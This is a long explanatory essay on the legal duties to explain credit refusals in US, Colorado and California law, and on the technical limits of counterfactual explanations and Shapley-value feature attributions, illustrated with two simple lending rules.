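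According to the Federal Reserve, the notice must also state that the credit bureau did not make the decision and cannot give the specific reasons for it. The EU's Court of Justice took nearly the opposite view in SCHUFA. American law places the duty to explain on the lender, which knows the cut-off but may have to explain a score it did not compute.

Employers and insurers that act on a consumer report must also send a notice under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, but they do not have to give reasons for their decision. The federal duty to state principal reasons applies to credit decisions.

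### Complex models and the withdrawn guidance

For three years the CFPB explained how these rules apply to machine learning. In Circular 2022-03, from May 2022, it said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if it then cannot give specific and accurate reasons. A lender could not excuse itself by saying that its model was too opaque to understand. In a footnote, the CFPB added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so lenders must be able to validate the approximation, which may not be possible with less interpretable models.

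The sample forms in Regulation B list common reasons for refusing credit, which lenders can tick. In Circular 2023-03, from September 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick a reason just because it was on the form. If a lender cut somebody's credit limit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would probably be too vague, and the lender might have to name the type of business or the goods.

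On 12 May 2025 the CFPB withdrew both circulars, along with 65 other guidance documents, under a general policy of issuing less guidance. It gave no reason specific to these two.

ECOA and Regulation B, which the withdrawn circulars interpreted, still bind lenders and contain no exception for complex models. Under Appendix C of Regulation B, a lender that ticks the closest reason on the form still does not comply if the actual factor was different. For example, a lender that considers only references from banks has to write "insufficient bank references" rather than "insufficient credit references". The copy of Regulation B used here is from CustomsMobile, a website that republishes federal regulations and last checked this copy for updates in August 2026.

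The more serious loss is the demand that lenders validate post-hoc explanations. The accuracy requirement arguably implies it, since a lender that has never compared its explanations with its model cannot know whether the reasons it gives are accurate. But Regulation B does not explicitly require validation or set a standard for how closely explanations must match the model.

In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B to remove the effects test. Under that test, a lender could break the law by using a neutral rule that fell much more heavily on a protected group, even without intending to discriminate. When the CFPB proposed the change in November 2025, it argued that ECOA lacks the language about effects that other statutes contain. In *Comments on Equal Credit Opportunity Act Regulation B Proposed Rule* (2025), opponents quote this argument and reply that the act's ban on discrimination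 "on the basis of" a characteristic does cover effects, and that the test had led lenders to adopt fairer practices.

The amendment appears not to have changed the notice duty. The summary of the CFPB's proposal, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)*, lists disparate impact, discouragement of applicants and special purpose credit programs, but not notices.

Even so, the amendment makes a notice less useful for contesting a refusal. An applicant who learned that length of residence had counted against them could once have argued that this factor excludes recent immigrants without good reason. Under Regulation B, they must now show that the lender treated them differently because of a protected characteristic, which they can rarely do from a list of factor names. State law, or the Fair Housing Act for home loans, may still offer another way to contest the refusal.

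### When the reasons are false

Applicants can sue under ECOA, but, as with the GDPR, public authorities are better placed to discover that an explanation is false. In November 2023 the CFPB ordered Citibank to pay $25.9 million after finding that employees had singled out credit card applicants whose surnames they took to be Armenian, then given false reasons for refusing them. The reasons came from people rather than a model, and each probably looked ordinary to the applicant.

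In July 2025 the student lender Earnest Operations agreed to pay $2.5 million to settle allegations by the Massachusetts attorney general about its underwriting, including its use of an AI model. Most of the case concerned discrimination, but the state also alleged that Earnest had given rejected applicants inaccurate reasons. Because the company settled, no court ruled on how closely a lender's stated reasons must match its model. The case shows, however, that a state can still pursue inaccurate notices after the federal agency has withdrawn its guidance.

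### Colorado's law on automated decisions

On 1 January 2027, Colorado will begin to require explanations in many areas besides credit. *Senate Bill 26-189* covers education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits, with some exemptions. It replaces a 2024 AI law that never took effect. The new law applies when a system's output materially influences a consequential decision, meaning the output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome.

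Colorado's amended AI law gives a company 30 days after a decision that goes against someone to describe, in plain language, the decision and the AI system's role in it. The company must also explain how to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data used. People can request the data and correct errors in it. *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026) presents access to the data as one of the law's main demands on lenders.

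The statute does not require the company to give the person principal reasons. Its closest provision lets a person request human review where this is commercially reasonable, and requires the reviewer to have enough information to understand "the principal factors used to generate the output". This gives the technical account to someone with the training to use it and the authority to override the decision. But an applicant who does not know what counted against them can hardly tell whether to request a review or what to say in it.

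The attorney general has proposed rules to fill this gap. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), a draft from 11 August, would require companies to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically. In some respects the draft goes further than Regulation B. If a principal reason was a score, the company would have to disclose the score and the personal data behind it. If the reason was an inference about the person, the company would have to identify the inference. A company that cannot accurately explain the principal reasons for the system's influence would be in breach, which is close to the position the CFPB took in 2022. However, the draft requires no more than the federal commentary does on direction and amount, and it accepts "credit score and length of employment" as specific enough.

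The attorney general may lack the authority to add this requirement. AFSA (2026), a lenders' trade association, argued that the draft exceeds the department's authority in several places. The attorney general has a reasonable answer, because although the statute does not mention principal reasons for the person, it allows the rules to clarify the "specific elements" of the disclosure.

The rules may also have changed since August. The timetable on the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page included a revised draft and a hearing on 26 October. The department published an interim draft on 6 October. It had not published final rules by the hearing, and the attorney general has until 1 January 2027 to adopt them.

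The October draft addresses whether the system made a difference to a human's decision, a causal question that Article 86 of the AI Act leaves open. Crenshaw (2026) describes the proposal in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, a submission for the US Chamber of Commerce. The draft presumes material influence if the output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it was consistent with the outcome. The company can rebut this presumption, for example by showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information.

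Crenshaw objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the system. The objection is logically correct, but only the company has evidence of what the reviewer did, so it seems sensible to require the company, rather than the applicant, to produce it. The statute also explicitly allows the attorney general to adopt presumptions on this point.

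Crenshaw also wants the attorney general to exclude tools that only apply thresholds set by people, which are the easiest systems to explain. Rule A could then fall outside this law as well as the AI Act.

Under Colorado's statute, a lender that sends the federal notice need not send another one if the federal notice also meets Colorado's requirements. Read literally, the statute requires the lender to add a description of the system's role. The August draft would not require that description, but the lender would still have to add information about the system, the data and the person's rights. A lender that sends no federal notice for a decision, such as a bank's decision to refer an overdue card debt to collections, would have to make the full Colorado disclosure.

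The August draft extends this shortcut to employers that send notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In one of its examples, an employer uses a system that draws on consumer reports to pick 10 of 87 applicants for interviews, and sends the federal notice to the other 77. Since that notice does not have to include reasons, these applicants could learn less than people rejected by an employer that used no consumer report. This may be an oversight, but unless the final rules correct it, the draft's requirement to give principal reasons would exclude many job applicants.

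Only the attorney general can enforce the Colorado law. Until 2030, companies will generally get 60 days to correct a violation if the attorney general thinks it can be corrected, unless they violated the law knowingly or repeatedly. A person who receives a false explanation cannot sue under this law, but a loan applicant may still be able to sue under ECOA.

### California's narrower rules

California's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that people will be able to ask how the system processed their information, including its parameters and the specific output, and how the business used that output. As written, the rules require a fuller explanation of the system than Colorado's statute or Regulation B does. That explanation could include a score and a cut-off, which American lenders otherwise usually don't have to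 disclose.

But the rules cover far fewer decisions. They apply only to businesses above certain thresholds for revenue or data, and the underlying privacy act exempts much of the financial data that lenders hold. The rules also apply only if the system substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover a system if a reviewer knows how to interpret its output, considers that output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. If the Rule A lender had such a reviewer look at every application, it would not have to give our applicant an explanation under the California rules, even if the reviewer almost always followed the score.

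## Counterfactual explanations

None of these laws requires a counterfactual explanation, although the EU's Court of Justice suggested that one might be enough in a case like CK's. Wachter and colleagues had already argued in 2017 that companies should give counterfactuals on request for any automated decision, favourable or not, even if a human was also involved. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to somebody who earns £30,000 and tells them that it would have approved the loan if they earned £45,000.

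They saw this as a way around two objections to a right to explanation: that nobody can explain a complex model's inner workings to a layperson, and that companies would have to reveal trade secrets if they tried.

### Finding the nearest approval

A great many changes would turn a refusal into an approval. Our applicant, with an income of 40 and savings of 5, would get the loan under Rule A with an income of 500, but knowing this is no help. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the smallest change that produces the other outcome, an idea they take from the philosophical notion of the closest possible world. They write the search as an optimisation problem:

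minimise over x′, maximise over λ: λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual data, and x′ is the altered data to be found. The trained model f gives the output f(x′) for the altered data, and y′ is the output the applicant needs. The squared term penalizes the difference between these two outputs. The function d measures how far the altered data are from the actual data. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty relative to that distance, and the search raises λ step by step until f(x′) is close enough to y′. Under Rule A, x is (40, 5), f adds income to twice the savings, and y′ is 60.

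A counterfactual search works in much the same way as training a model, except that it adjusts the data and holds the model's internal weights fixed, rather than the reverse. The same software can do both, so the method works even for a neural network whose inner workings nobody can interpret.

Finding a counterfactual requires running the model many times, but the lender can do this in private. The applicant receives only their own figures and the altered ones, which show how the outcome depends on facts outside the system. A counterfactual computed on the real model is exactly true of that model, unlike a set of rules that imitates it, but it applies to only one combination of figures. Wachter and colleagues accept that counterfactuals may be insufficient where people need to understand how a system works, and do not provide the statistical evidence needed to assess it for bias.

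### The choice of distance

Our applicant can get the ten missing points under Rule A with an income of 50 or savings of 10. Which of these is the smallest change depends on d.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that input, then adding up the results. To get the MAD for income, the lender finds the median income, works out how much each person's income differs from it, and takes the median of those differences. A change then counts as small if people commonly differ by that much. The table shows what the search would report for our applicant under this distance and two simpler ones, using invented MADs.

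| Distance | Reported income | Reported savings |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the changes, in thousands of euros | 40 | 10 |
| Sum of the squared changes | 42 | 9 |
| Sum of the changes divided by MADs of 12 (income) and 4 (savings) | 50 | 5 |
| Sum of the changes divided by MADs of 12 (income) and 8 (savings) | 40 | 10 |

All of these answers are true. Squaring favours small changes to several inputs, while the plain sums tend to change as few inputs as possible, so their results are easier to communicate. The last two rows differ only in how much savings vary among the people in the lender's data. Two lenders that both use Rule A could therefore give the same person different advice because their customers differ.

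An experiment by Wachter and colleagues shows how much a counterfactual can depend on the distance measure. They trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, then asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 2.7 and an exam score of 18.3. When distance was measured by squared changes with no adjustment for scale, the search returned a grade average of 8.4, which is impossible. Grade averages cover a much narrower range than exam scores, so an enormous improvement in grades counted as a small change. With the MAD adjustment, the search returned the same grade average the student already had and an exam score of 34.9.

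Under Rule B, both figures have to rise to their minimums, so (50, 10) is the nearest approval by any reasonable measure of distance.

### Two sufficient causes of refusal

Under Rule A, our applicant's low income and low savings each pass the courts' but-for test, because the lender would have approved the loan if either one had not been low.

Under Rule B, neither shortfall was a but-for cause of the refusal, because each was enough for a refusal on its own. If the applicant's income had been 50, the lender would still have refused because of the savings, and if the savings had been 10, it would still have refused because of the income. Courts face the same difficulty when two fires, each large enough to destroy a house, reach it together. If a regulator defined the reasons for a decision as its but-for causes, taken one at a time, the Rule B lender could claim that it had no reasons.

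In 2005 Pearl and the computer scientist Joseph Halpern published a definition of actual cause that covers such cases. Under this definition, we may alter other facts before applying the but-for test, as long as those alterations would not have changed the outcome by themselves. If the applicant's savings had been 10, the lender would still have refused, but if the income had also been 50, the lender would have approved. The low income is therefore an actual cause of the refusal, and by the same reasoning so are the low savings. A cause must also contain nothing superfluous, which excludes the applicant's shoe size.

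Halpern revised the definition in 2015 so that we may hold other facts at their actual values but not change them. Under this version, the two shortfalls together are the cause, and each alone is only part of it. The revised version matches the counterfactual (50, 10), in which both figures change, while the original matches a notice that lists income and savings as separate reasons. Under either version, a lender that mentions only one shortfall has given an incomplete explanation.

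Amgoud and Cooper (2026), in *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, draw a related distinction between necessary and sufficient reasons. A necessary reason is a set of facts about the applicant that, had they been different, would have changed the decision. A sufficient reason is a set of new facts that would have changed the decision. If the Rule B lender recorded only whether an applicant met each minimum, failing both would be a necessary reason for our applicant's refusal. With the actual figures there is no necessary reason, because every alternative value must change the decision, and an income of 39 with savings of 4 would not.

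Sufficient reasons can be weak or strong. Under Rule A, savings of 10 are enough only if income doesn't fall below 40, while savings of 30 would be enough even with no income. The second guarantee is much stronger, but to get it the applicant would have to save another €25,000 rather than €5,000.

Amgoud and Cooper list nine axioms that one might want a method for producing counterfactuals to satisfy, and prove that seven combinations of them are impossible. For example, no method can always give an answer, name only facts that are new to the applicant, and guarantee a different decision whatever else is true. Nearly all existing methods lack the guarantee and produce weak sufficient reasons. A regulator could require such a guarantee where one exists, but not for every applicant and every model.

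### Several answers, realistic answers, achievable answers

Since the smallest change may not be the most useful one, researchers have added further requirements. Each has a cost.

One remedy is to report several counterfactuals and let the applicant choose. Wachter and colleagues recommend this, and their search can produce a varied set if it is run from different random starting points. For our applicant, the lender would report both the income of 50 and the savings of 10, so the choice of distance measure would matter much less.

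Counterfactuals appealed to companies because they kept models secret, but they do so only if a lender gives out few of them, since the more it gives out, the more it reveals about its model. *Counterfactual Explanations for Model Ensembles Using Entropic Risk Measures* (2025) notes that counterfactuals help outsiders reconstruct a model because they lie so close to the boundary between refusal and approval. Rule A is an extreme case, because a competitor who knows that it is a weighted sum needs only our applicant's two counterfactuals to work out that savings count twice as much as income, and where the cut-off lies on that scale.

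Another requirement is plausibility, which *Fair Recourse for All* (Ezzeddine, Ammar et al., 2026) defines as keeping the altered values within the range seen in the data and excluding outliers. This would rule out a grade average of 8.4. But the nearest plausible approval may be farther away than the nearest approval of any kind, so the applicant may have to change more. The lender also needs a way to decide what is plausible, and applicants may get worse advice if few people in the data resemble them.

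Most methods also try to change only what the applicant can change, since an applicant can't become younger. Amgoud and Cooper point out that this restriction sometimes leaves no explanation to give. It can also conceal why the lender refused. Suppose a lender added to Rule A a deduction of 10 points for anyone under 25. A 24-year-old with an income of 50 and savings of 5 would score 50 and learn that savings of 10 would have been enough, but not that an otherwise identical 30-year-old would get the loan.

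In the law school experiment, the final counterfactuals for both black students changed their exam scores and also changed their race to white, which was evidence that the network treated race as relevant. Limiting counterfactuals to features a person can change would have removed that evidence. Wachter and colleagues warn that the absence of race from a counterfactual does not prove that a model ignores race. In their own experiment, the counterfactuals for the three white students left race unchanged, even though they came from the same network.

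Even with all these requirements, similar applicants can receive very different advice. Ezzeddine and colleagues describe two people with comparable finances, one of whom is told to earn 10,000 more and the other to find a co-signer and improve their credit score. They also cite research in which minor changes to the data made recourse take up to 20 times more effort for marginalised groups. A lender can correct for this by building fairness into the search, but then it is no longer looking only for the easiest change for each applicant.

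### How hard it is to find the smallest change

Finding the nearest approval is easy under Rule A but can be practically impossible for a large model. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) collects known results for different kinds of model. Efficient methods exist for simple linear classifiers, single decision trees, and monotonic models, in which raising an input never works against the applicant. The problem is NP-hard for common neural networks and combinations of many trees, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time as the model grows, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

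Artelt and colleagues prove that for three kinds of model, no efficient method can guarantee a counterfactual within a fixed factor of the best one, unless NP-hard problems can be solved efficiently. The three are neural networks with a single hidden layer, combinations of trees, and models that compare an applicant with the most similar past cases. The result holds even if the permitted factor grows exponentially with the size of the model. Artelt and colleagues judge a counterfactual by the quantity that Wachter and colleagues minimise, which combines the distance with how far the output misses its target.

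Additional requirements can make counterfactuals hard to compute. For a linear classifier, finding the nearest input that would be approved is easy, but finding the nearest plausible one can be NP-hard if the plausibility test is a neural network. For monotonic models, finding one counterfactual is easy, but listing all of them is hard.

Lenders may still be able to find useful counterfactuals, because these results concern the worst case and assume inputs with a limited set of values, such as yes or no. A lender with 30 yes-or-no inputs could test every change to one or two of them with 465 runs of the model. This search might find nothing, but any counterfactual it found would be correct and short. Artelt and colleagues suggest accepting a reasonably good counterfactual in many applications, and choosing a different kind of model where finding the best one matters.

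Checking a counterfactual is much easier than finding the best one. Anybody with access to the model can enter the altered figures and see whether the decision changes to an approval. Amgoud and Cooper show that it is hard in general to confirm that no smaller change would have worked. A regulator can therefore easily enforce a duty to state a change that works, but a duty to state the smallest change may be impossible to check for a complex model.

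### The objection from hidden choices

Barocas and colleagues argue that even a correct counterfactual depends on assumptions that the recipient cannot see. They first point out that a model's inputs are not actions. "Increase your income" could mean finding another job, asking for a raise or working longer hours, and the model contains no information about which of these the applicant can do. The time each change takes also matters. Suppose an applicant would qualify either with $5,000 more income or after six more months in the same job. If earning the raise would take six months of exhausting work, they may as well wait. If they need the money now and have a better offer, changing jobs may be the right advice.

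Only a causal model can capture an action's side effects, such as a job change resetting the length of employment. If the lender tells an applicant to raise their income and reduce their debt, the applicant has no reason to suspect that leaving their employer would hurt the next application. Actions also have effects outside the application. Someone who wants a new job for its health insurance would be foolish to turn it down to keep a longer employment record.

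The next premise is that the same change can be harder for one person than for another. The MAD measures how much an input varies in a dataset, not how hard it is for a particular person to change. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make a year in a job equivalent to $5,000 of income, and another whose data make it equivalent to $10,000. Neither figure depends on the applicant's effort. Saving €5,000 may take our applicant a few months if they live with their parents and several years if they have children.

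The lender therefore has to choose what to disclose. To choose well, it would need to know about the applicant's health, family and plans, so an explanation meant to respect people's autonomy would require intruding on their privacy. The lender may also choose in its own interest. Loans have different interest rates, and a counterfactual has to describe how to qualify for a particular one. A lender could tell an applicant how to qualify for an expensive loan and not mention a cheaper one they could get by reducing their debt first.

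Barocas and colleagues make much the same complaint about the principal reasons that American lenders must state. Both kinds of explanation disclose only a few factors and rely on some way of comparing unlike quantities. But they can easily disagree. An American lender could give our applicant's income as the leading reason, while the nearest approval, by the simplest measure of distance, requires a change only in savings. The applicant would be right to ask about income if they wanted to challenge the decision, even though saving would be the right way to get the loan.

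Wachter and colleagues had already answered part of this. They acknowledged that a change of career could invalidate the advice, and proposed offering several counterfactuals, including some that change related inputs together. Barocas and colleagues reply that a lender that gives enough counterfactuals, or lets people experiment freely, will eventually reveal its model. Lenders that want to keep their models secret will therefore limit both.

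Wachter and colleagues have a better answer for people who want to find errors. If the bank has recorded savings of 5 when the true figure is 10, the counterfactual shows that the mistake decided the outcome. Nobody has to act on it, so side effects and the burden on the applicant don't matter. An error in one record need not imply an error in another, so it is reasonable to change one input and hold the others fixed. The first three premises are therefore serious objections to counterfactuals as advice, but much weaker ones when the aim is to check the data. The fourth applies in both cases, because the lender can still choose a counterfactual that doesn't involve the wrong figure.

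Barocas and colleagues want the law, at a minimum, to make lenders disclose how they generate their explanations. They also suggest considering a legal duty to act in the applicant's interest, like a lawyer's duty to a client, and studying what people do after they receive such explanations. Disclosure would cost lenders little and would at least let an authority see which distance measure a lender had chosen, but few applicants would get much from it.

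### Missing the target slightly

An applicant who acts on a counterfactual explanation will rarely end up with exactly the figures it specifies. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados et al., 2026) describes a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and $4,000 in the bank. Her lender refuses her and suggests a balance of $14,000. She plans to raise her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34. By then her income and age will also have changed, and the counterfactual did not account for either change.

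Her plan assumes monotonicity, which means that if a balance of $14,000 is enough, so is $16,000, and a higher income can't hurt. It also assumes stability, which means that the advice remains valid if her other circumstances change a little. Most people would probably make both assumptions without noticing.

Monotonicity can easily fail. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to favour people with two to four years in their job over those with five or more. Someone told to stay until they reach three years could stay for five and lose the advantage. A model's score may also dip between the applicant's present position and the target, so that a person who gets halfway there is worse off than before.

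Stability can fail even under a rule as simple as Rule A. Günther and colleagues call a counterfactual stable if the model approves every point in some box that extends past it on all sides. The nearest approval for our applicant, with savings of 10, scores exactly 60. If their income then falls from 40 to 39, they score 59 and the lender refuses them again. This happens because searching for the smallest change tends to put the applicant on the boundary.

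A lender can fix this by asking for slightly more than the smallest change, which is often poor advice. With savings of 12, the applicant would score 64, and the lender would approve them as long as their income stayed above 38 and their savings above 11. The applicant has to save €2,000 more for that margin.

Günther and colleagues also consider stability around the starting point, where the same advice would work for people with slightly different figures. They prove that a counterfactual with neither kind of stability is uninformative, in the technical sense that it gives no reliable information about how the model behaves beyond the single point. Either kind of stability makes it informative, but monotonicity alone does not. The stable region may be too small to be useful, so they propose that the lender tell the applicant its size on an "explanation card".

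The applicant cannot tell from the counterfactual alone whether either assumption holds, but the lender can, at least for some models. Requiring a model to be monotonic in inputs such as income and savings would remove the danger of overshooting on them, and if the whole model is monotonic, the nearest approval is also easy to compute. However, the model could no longer use patterns in the opposite direction, some of which may be real.

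### When the lender changes the model

Lenders regularly retrain their models on new data, so the decision boundary may move while an applicant is still following the advice. The applicant may then do exactly what the lender said and still be rejected. *Coverage-Validity-Aware Algorithmic Recourse* (2023) treats this as a separate problem from small differences between applicants or in how they carry out the advice.

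The smallest change that would earn approval is again the most likely to fail if the rule changes. Suppose the Rule A lender tells every refused applicant the smallest change that would have been enough, then raises its cut-off from 60 to 62. Everyone who followed the advice exactly scores 60 and is refused. With savings of 12, our applicant would have passed at the new cut-off, but not at 65.

*Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild* (2020) generalizes this by proving a lower bound on the probability that a change in the model will invalidate the advice. It also shows a trade-off between this probability and the effort needed to follow the advice. In its experiments, advice from leading methods could become invalid when developers updated models with later data, data from another place, or corrected data. *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse* (2021) introduces a method for finding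 advice that would still work under a set of possible future models.

It is hard to know which future models to allow for. *Robust to Which Model Change?* (2026) tests methods for producing robust counterfactuals on four datasets against eight kinds of model change. Some methods guarantee that their advice will remain valid if the model's parameters change by no more than a set amount, but the tests show that this guarantee does little to predict what happens after retraining. A method can also look more robust than it is if one ignores how many applicants it finds a counterfactual for and how much those applicants would have to change. A failure rate measured for one dataset and one kind of change is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a particular lender's applicants. The lender can measure its own rate fairly easily by running the counterfactuals it has already given out through the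 new model before deploying it.

All of these methods protect applicants by requiring more of them. *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) proposes sharing the burden through model multiplicity, the fact that several different models often perform about equally well. When a lender retrains, it could, for instance, choose one of these models that still approves most people who followed its earlier advice.

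Wachter and colleagues suggest letting lenders treat a counterfactual as a contractual promise, so that anyone who meets its terms within a set period gets the loan even if the model has changed. This would shift the risk of retraining to the lender, which decides when to retrain and can estimate the effect. It would also make lenders more careful about the counterfactuals they offer. But a counterfactual assumes that everything else stays the same, so the promise would have to specify which other changes cancel it. Losing a job presumably would, but turning 34 presumably should not, and the lender would have to check that the birthday alone doesn't change its model's decision.

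## Feature attributions

A feature attribution shows how much each fact about an applicant counted against them. A counterfactual can leave this out even when it shows the applicant how to get a loan. Regulation B's two methods work only for scores that add up separate points for each input, so for most machine-learning models lenders need another way to divide the difference between the applicant's score and the reference group's among the inputs. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) reports that American lenders typically use SHAP or LIME and list the top-scoring inputs in the letter to the applicant.

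### How the Shapley value divides the difference

SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) is based on a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of joint work when each person's contribution depends on who has already joined. People join one at a time, and each is credited with what they add on joining. A person's share is the average of these credits over every possible joining order.

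In a credit model, the inputs take the place of the people. The calculation starts with the reference group's values and switches the inputs to the applicant's values one at a time, recording how far the output moves at each switch. For input j, the Shapley value is

φ(j) = sum over S of [ |S|! × (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

d is the number of inputs, and S runs over every set of inputs that excludes j. The function v(S) is the model's average output when the inputs in S have the applicant's values and the rest vary as they do in the reference group. The first bracket is the proportion of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in S come before j. The second is the change in average output when j is also switched to the applicant's value. With two inputs, there are two orderings, and each has a weight of one half.

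*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes that only the Shapley value satisfies all four of the following axioms. Efficiency requires the shares to add up to the difference between the applicant's output and the group's average. Symmetry requires two inputs that always add the same amount to get the same share. A third axiom gives zero to any input that never adds anything. Linearity requires that if a model averages two other models, its shares are the averages of theirs. These are sensible conditions for dividing a total, but none of them concerns what would happen if the applicant's income or savings changed.

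The number of sets doubles with every input and passes a million at 20, so software usually approximates the result.

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) describes how LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) works. The software generates artificial applicants around the real one, runs the model on them, and fits a simple formula, typically a weighted sum, to the results, counting the closest applicants most. The weights in that formula are the attribution. They describe how the model behaves near the real applicant, as far as a weighted sum can, rather than how the applicant differs from a group.

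### Additive scores

Switching income from 52 to 40 lowers a Rule A score by 12 points whatever the savings are, so the order of switching makes no difference. Compared with all applicants, our applicant has Shapley values of −12 for income and −8 for savings, which account for the 20-point gap between their score of 50 and the group's average of 70. Compared with people who just pass, the values are −5 for income and −6 for savings. These values equal the shortfalls that Regulation B's two methods produce. SHAP doesn't determine which comparison group is right, so income still ranks first in one comparison and savings in the other.

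If the rule is a weighted sum like this one, the applicant can also calculate a feature's weight from its attribution and the reference group's average. Suppose the lender reports −8 for savings and an average of €9,000. The applicant's savings are €4,000 below that average, which lowers their score by 8 points, so each thousand euros is worth two points. An American notice does not have to give either figure. The calculation also fails for any feature on which the applicant matches the average. An applicant with the average income of €52,000 gets zero for income, although another thousand euros would still raise their score.

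### One attribution for two rules

Rule B has no points to divide, so a lender using it would have to attribute the decision itself, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0. Suppose the lender compares our applicant with one approved applicant, who has an income of 55 and savings of 12. The calculation requires Rule B's decision for every combination of the two people's figures. The table shows these decisions, along with Rule A's.

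| Income | Savings | Rule A | Rule B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 | 12 | Approved | Approved |
| 40 | 12 | Approved | Refused |
| 55 | 5 | Approved | Refused |
| 40 | 5 | Refused | Refused |

Under Rule B, the first input to switch turns the approval into a refusal and receives the whole −1, while the second receives 0. Each input switches first in one of the two orders, so each receives an average of −1/2. Under Rule A, the first switch changes nothing and the second causes the refusal, so each input again receives an average of −1/2.

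This is a reasonable way to share responsibility for the refusal. But the applicant will probably want to know next whether improving only income or only savings would have been enough. Under Rule A, our applicant would have got the loan with either the other person's income or the other person's savings, while under Rule B neither alone would have been enough. Both lenders could truthfully write "income and savings counted equally", but an applicant who responded by saving €7,000 would get the loan only from the lender using Rule A.

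The Rule A lender could avoid the problem by attributing the score, which gives −15 and −14. This works because the score is additive, but a large model's score can also contain combinations like Rule B's.

### Applicants who could not exist

To compute these values, the lender had to work out what it would decide about someone with one person's income and the other's savings. With more inputs, some combinations are absurd, such as a 22-year-old with thirty years in the same job. Interventional SHAP, the standard version, includes them all. The training data contains no such people, so the model's output for them may be arbitrary, yet that output affects the attributions for ordinary applicants.

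The conditional version avoids this by averaging only over people who share the values already switched, but it can attribute part of a score to a feature the rule ignores. Suppose the application form also asks about the applicant's car, which Rule A doesn't use. Half of all applicants have savings of 5 and an old car, the other half have savings of 13 and a new one, and income is unrelated to either. Our applicant's car is old, which implies savings of 5, so when the car is switched before the savings, the expected score falls by 8 points at that step. Averaged over all orders, the conditional version attributes −4 to savings and −4 to the car, while the interventional version attributes −8 to savings and 0 to the car.

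Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the interventional version is right because the question is what an input does to the model, not what it reveals about other inputs. SHAP's theoretical justification used conditional averages, but parts of the software used unconditional ones as an approximation. In their view, the approximation was correct, and researchers who tried to improve it made it worse.

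*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) reports, however, that some researchers want an attribution to include indirect influence. An authority looking for discrimination, for example, might want to know whether a model's scores closely follow applicants' race even if race is not an input.

For a notice to the applicant, however, the law mostly determines which version to use. Both Regulation B and the judgment in CK's case require the factors or data that the company actually used, so a lender should not list the car if its model ignored it. The interventional version never gives credit to an input the model ignores. That makes it the safer choice, provided the lender checks how much the result depends on combinations of features that no real applicant could have.

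Even the interventional version only intervenes on the model's inputs, and leaves out how a change in the applicant's income would affect their savings. Two other versions are meant to account for this effect. With causal Shapley values, changing one input also changes the others, as it would in the applicant's life. Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye, Colin Rowat and Ilya Feige proposed in 2020, use only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and so no longer satisfy the symmetry axiom.

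Suppose every extra €4,000 of income raises a person's savings by €1,000. Setting income to 40 would then lower average savings from 9 to 6. The table compares our applicant with all applicants under Rule A.

| Version | Income | Savings |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | −12 | −8 |
| Causal | −15 | −5 |
| Asymmetric | −18 | −2 |

Every row adds up to −20. The causal and asymmetric versions attribute part of the effect of low savings to low income, because low income helped cause the low savings. That may be useful to someone deciding what to do, but it mixes the lender's rule with an account of why the applicant's savings are low, which the lender has to get from another source. Someone who reads "income, −18" could easily think that the lender gives savings almost no weight.

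*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends that anyone who reports Shapley values say which version they computed. The advice is for researchers, but it applies at least as strongly to a lender, because an applicant cannot tell the versions apart by looking at the numbers.

### What an attribution does not reveal

The trouble with Rules A and B turns out to be general. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider someone who sees an attribution and wants to know how the model would respond to a change in one input, for instance whether more income would raise or lower the score. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the difference from the reference group. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate components, one for each input, an input's share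 depends only on its own component. SHAP meets both conditions. For all such methods,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

A person might use a feature attribution to test the hypothesis that more income helps. Specificity is the chance that they accept the hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance that they reject it when it is false, each measured on the model where they do worst. Flipping a coin instead gives one half for both. The theorem means that no way of reading the attribution guarantees anything better.

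The result rests on two assumptions. First, the input must be able to vary continuously around the applicant's value, and part of the reference group must lie outside that neighbourhood. Second, the lender's model must come from a class flexible enough that its behaviour near the applicant does not limit its behaviour elsewhere, which is true of reasonably large neural networks. The proof works by holding the model's behaviour near the applicant fixed, whatever that behaviour is, and changing the model farther away until the attribution takes any desired value. A share of −8 for savings is therefore compatible with a model in which more savings help, do harm or make no difference. The result does not apply to linear models, because their behaviour in one place determines their behaviour everywhere.

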